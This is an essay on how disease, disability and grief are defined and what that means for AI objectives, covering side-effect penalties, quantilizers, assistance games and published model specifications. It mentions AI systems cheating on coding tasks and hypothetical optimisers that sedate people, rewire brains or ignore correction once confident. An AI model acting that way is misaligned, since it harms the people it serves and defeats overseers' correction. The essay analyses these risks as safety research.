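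Grief hurts more than deafness does, but fewer people would call it a defect. In 1961 the psychiatrist George Engel asked whether grief was a disease, since it has a known cause, produces typical symptoms and stops people from functioning normally. Psychiatrists now diagnose *prolonged grief disorder* when grief stays severe for unusually long. ICD-11 requires at least six months, while the American manual requires at least twelve for adults. A widow who still longs for her husband every day after eight months can therefore have the disorder under ICD-11 but not under the American manual.

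In 2021, researchers in New York published a plan to test naltrexone, a drug for addiction, on people with prolonged grief. They reasoned that such grief resembles a craving for the person who died. Critics worried that the drug might also weaken people's attachments to the living. An optimiser that had only to lower grief scores would have no reason to avoid this effect, because people without attachments do not grieve.

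### Disease as impaired function

The philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to define disease without relying on anyone's preferences. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), he begins with a *reference class*, a group of members of a species of the same sex and similar age. The *function* of a body part is what it typically contributes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. A disease is an internal state that reduces a part's ability to perform its function below what is typical for the class.

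On this account, an 80-year-old man whose kidneys filter less blood than they did at 30 is healthy if they work as well as those of other men his age. Deafness is a disease even if the deaf person is content, because hearing typically helps people survive. Grief is probably not a disease, since nearly everyone who loses someone close feels it. Boorse regarded such judgments as matters of biological fact. He thought that whether to treat a condition was a separate question that depended on values.

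Elselijn Kingma replied in 2007 that biological facts do not determine which people to compare. Among heavy drinkers, a scarred liver is typical. We don't treat heavy drinkers as a reference class, but apparently only because we already think the scarring is unhealthy. If we compared the man of 80 with all adult men, his kidneys would count as diseased, so the dispute over old age becomes a dispute about which reference class to use. Boorse also has to say how far below typical an ability must fall to count as disease, and any cut-off looks somewhat arbitrary.

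Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a disorder requires harm as well as failed function, with harm judged by the standards of the person's culture. After a vasectomy, for example, a man's body no longer does something that typically contributes to reproduction, so Boorse's definition seems to make his condition pathological even though he chose it. Wakefield's definition does not make it a disorder, because it does him no harm.

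Boorse's standard is close to the one that natural selection applied to our ancestors. People mostly agree with it because they want hearts, lungs and eyes that work, but the vasectomy example shows that they don't always agree. An AI could learn to apply the standard without caring about survival or reproduction, just as a vegetarian could learn to grade beef, and the standard would give it no reason to repair anything.

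If developers made "restore normal function" the objective, an AI system would promote reproduction more consistently than people do and would classify every vasectomy as a fault. A system with the objective "reduce suffering" would overlook infertility in anyone who didn't mind it, and would treat a widow's grief in the first week as an emergency.

### Disability and surroundings

In 1976 the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British activist group, argued that society disables people. It distinguished *impairment*, such as legs that don't work, from *disability*, the exclusion that results when, say, a library has only stairs. Mike Oliver, a sociologist who used a wheelchair, later named this the *social model* of disability.

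Until the early twentieth century, inherited deafness was common on the island of Martha's Vineyard in Massachusetts, and many hearing islanders also knew sign language. Deaf islanders farmed, married and held office much like everyone else. They could hear no better than deaf people in Boston, but they were far less disabled. An AI system that used Boorse's standard would try to treat deafness, whereas one that used the social model would teach hearing people to sign.

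Critics such as Tom Shakespeare, a disabled sociologist, accept that stairs disable people but deny that such barriers account for all of disability. Ramps and changes in public attitudes don't relieve chronic pain or extend the life of someone with a degenerative disease. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes takes a middle position, arguing that a physical disability can make some things harder without making a person worse off overall, just as being gay in a hostile town can.

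Disabled people's reports about their own lives give this some support. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger published interviews with people who had serious and lasting disabilities, and 54 per cent of them described their quality of life as good or excellent. Outsiders would probably have guessed a lower figure. Some of the 54 per cent may have lowered their expectations, but we can't assume this whenever someone's answer surprises us. A model that learned about disability mainly from the writing of people without disabilities could make the same guess as those outsiders.

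### Limiting the task and its side effects

Even if people can't agree on what counts as a problem, developers can restrict what a system does about it. One way is to give it a *bounded task*, which has a clear end and limits on time, resources and methods. For example, the open-ended task "Reduce pain in this hospital" could be replaced with "By noon, give the ward sister a list of patients who have had no pain review this week." Drexler has argued that AI can provide most of what people want through services of this kind. The limit on methods matters most, because without it a system could meet even a modest target by sedating or killing people.

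The drawback is that a list-making program will never discover a better painkiller. A manager, human or artificial, could also combine a hundred bounded programs to pursue an unbounded goal, such as the shortest possible waiting list.

Developers can also limit how hard a system searches. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described a *quantilizer*, which ranks the plans that people might plausibly make and then chooses at random from, for example, the best 1 per cent, instead of taking the top one. If one in a million of those plans is disastrous, the chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most 1 in 10,000, even if they all rank in the best 1 per cent. An ordinary optimiser would choose a disastrous plan every time if it scored highest. But the quantilizer's risk accumulates with repeated use, and after 10,000 independent choices at that level of risk, the chance of at least one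 disaster is about 63 per cent.

A *side-effect penalty* reduces a plan's score according to how much else it changes:

score = benefit − λ × side effects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a system has to relieve a man's back pain. Cutting a nerve would bring a benefit of 10 but reduce what he can do by 6. Physiotherapy would bring a benefit of 7 and cost him 1 in lost time. The scores are 10 − 6λ and 7 − λ, so the system chooses physiotherapy once λ exceeds 0.6. If λ exceeds 7, it does nothing, since even physiotherapy changes too much.

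A system needs a baseline to measure side effects. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the system has a reason to prevent changes that other people make, such as the man's decision to move house. If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the system, a system that saved a dying woman could collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by letting her die, because she would have died without it. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind avoided this second problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

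Turner and colleagues suggested penalizing an action by how much it changes a system's ability to achieve a range of other goals. This penalty discourages the system from gaining power as well as from breaking things, but it protects the man's ability to walk only if some of those goals depend on his walking. A penalty on every change would also penalize the good results of a cure, such as a patient's return to work. To exempt those results, designers have to decide which changes people would welcome, which brings back the disagreement about standards.

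### A system that asks

Russell's approach leaves that decision to the person concerned. In an *assistance game*, a human and a machine both succeed to the extent that the human's preferences are satisfied, but only the human knows them. The machine has to learn about them from what the human says and does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues set out the mathematics in 2016.

Suppose a system could give a deaf woman hearing. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that she would welcome this, which would be worth +10 to her, and a probability of 0.4 that she would hate it, which would be worth −20. If the system acts without asking, the expected value is

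0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

Doing nothing is worth 0. If it asks, at a cost of 1 for her time and trouble, and acts only if she says yes, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

The system should ask first because, although most people would welcome the change, acting on the majority's behalf does harm on average.

If p is the probability that she would welcome the change, acting is worth 30p − 20 and asking is worth 10p − 1.

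| Probability that she would welcome it | Act without asking | Ask first | Do nothing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −18.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.6 | −2 | 5 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 7 | 8 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 0 | Act |

Asking is best between 0.1 and 0.95. Above that, the system is so confident that a question seems a waste of her time.

Critics of assistance games, including Yudkowsky, object that a machine that defers to people because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it is sure, as the coffee robot might. The table shows that if asking carries any penalty, the system stops asking even before it is certain. This does little damage if the system is right, but Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that a machine with a mistaken model of human preferences could become confident of the wrong answer and then ignore the people trying to correct it.

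Developers could therefore require consent however confident the system is. When p is 0.97, this rule lowers the expected value by 0.4 per person. If the system is overconfident and the true probability is 0.6, the rule raises the expected value by 7, from −2 to 5. The rule is therefore beneficial overall if the system is overconfident in this way more than about 5 per cent of the time (0.4 ÷ 7.4). Doctors work under a similar rule because some of their predecessors were overconfident.

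Asking for consent is less useful when the answer may be wrong. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps because her family is pressing her or because the system explained the operation badly. Asking is then worth 5 − 14e, which is less than doing nothing once e exceeds about 0.36. A deaf baby can't answer at all. A treatment can also change the preferences that should have decided whether to give it. A widower might refuse a drug that would end his grief by ending his attachment to his wife, but if he took it, he would probably not mind having done so.

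### Whether an intelligent system would misread its instructions

Some critics think such safeguards address a danger that could not arise. The title of Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) comes from a scenario by the psychologist Gary Marcus, in which a computer that has to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar scenario by Luke Muehlhauser, the machine rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed this, and he finds it odd to attribute the idea to a superintelligence.

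Loosemore's main argument is that such a machine would contradict itself. It would know that its concepts are imprecise, that it has to cut its searches short and that its design may contain errors. Yet for the scenario to work, it would have to reply "I don't care" when its programmers told it that the drip resulted from one of those errors. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks the doctrine belongs to an imagined type of AI that reasons by strict logic from explicit goals and has no working examples at human level. Human brains weigh many weak constraints at once, and he expects intelligent machines to do the same. He predicts that even a badly designed one would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

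Loosemore also proposes "checking code", which would compare the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and called it an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. He is right if the machine must check before doing anything else, but Yudkowsky is right if it treats approval as just another quantity to increase. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an imaginary wish-granting device avoids any future in which its user presses a "Regret Button", and a burning beam falls on the user as he reaches for it.

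The usual reply to Loosemore is that understanding an intention is different from caring about it. Rob Bensinger made this point in his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. A couple can understand why sexual desire evolved and still use contraception. Similarly, a machine could agree that its programmers never wanted the drip and still set it up. Loosemore's contradiction arises only if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant. If its goal is pleasure, the programmers' protest shows that the mistake was theirs rather than the machine's.

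This reply is logically sound, but it shows only that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, not that developers are likely to build one. Language models learn what people mean and what people approve of from the same texts, and later training rewards them for following instructions in the intended sense. Heylighen expects them to avoid steps that people would find implausible, and he puts the chance that one would suggest making paperclips out of people at zero. That is too confident, since models that understood what programmers wanted have still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Even so, it would now be very surprising if a chatbot answered a request for happiness with a plan for jars.

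A filter for plausible steps works less well against harm that respectable people have approved of. The Portuguese neurologist António Egas Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in 1949 for the lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the brain to treat mental illness. Surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of people. Many became calmer, and many lost their initiative and much of their personality. A model trained on the medical journals of the 1940s would have rated the operation plausible, just as one trained on the education journals of the 1880s would have recommended a ban on signing. Today's models are trained on later criticism of both, but they can't be trained on criticism that nobody has written yet.

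### What developers tell their models

Developers now publish rules on how far their models should respect people's own decisions. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible, while also minimising harm. The October version says these aims can conflict directly, for example when someone asks for instructions for self-harm. Models should generally obey users and developers, except in listed categories where they should refuse or give a safer answer. They should also express uncertainty, control side effects and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the point about side effects especially to agents, which often have to fill in the details of vague instructions.

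Anthropic relies more on judgment than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) tells Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude may express concern but should respect the choice. It should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. When it weighs possible harm, it should consider whether the person consented, how vulnerable they are and whether the effects can be reversed. If Claude doubts whether it should carry out a task, it should prefer raising concerns or declining to taking drastic action on its own. It should preferably do this before it starts, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway through.

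Two of their examples concern illness and loss. Someone with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work, so Claude should gently find out what they want to know. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have acted differently, Claude should not simply say that nothing could have helped. It might say that things are clearer in hindsight, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Claude's job here is to support the person truthfully, not to reduce their grief by any available means.

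These documents describe intended behaviour, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always behave as theirs describes. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from such documents, using AI models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that force a choice between two values, and found more than 70,000 on which twelve leading models differed significantly. They traced much of the disagreement to rules that conflict or leave room for interpretation, so better training alone would not remove it.

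*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for paternalism. It measures, among other things, whether assistants ask clarifying questions, leave important decisions to the user and avoid manipulating the user's values. Support for users' agency was generally low to moderate and varied widely between models. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a model can respect people's choices in one way and not in another. The benchmark scored written replies to simulated requests, which are weak evidence of what an agent would do if it could act on its own, for example by booking an operation.
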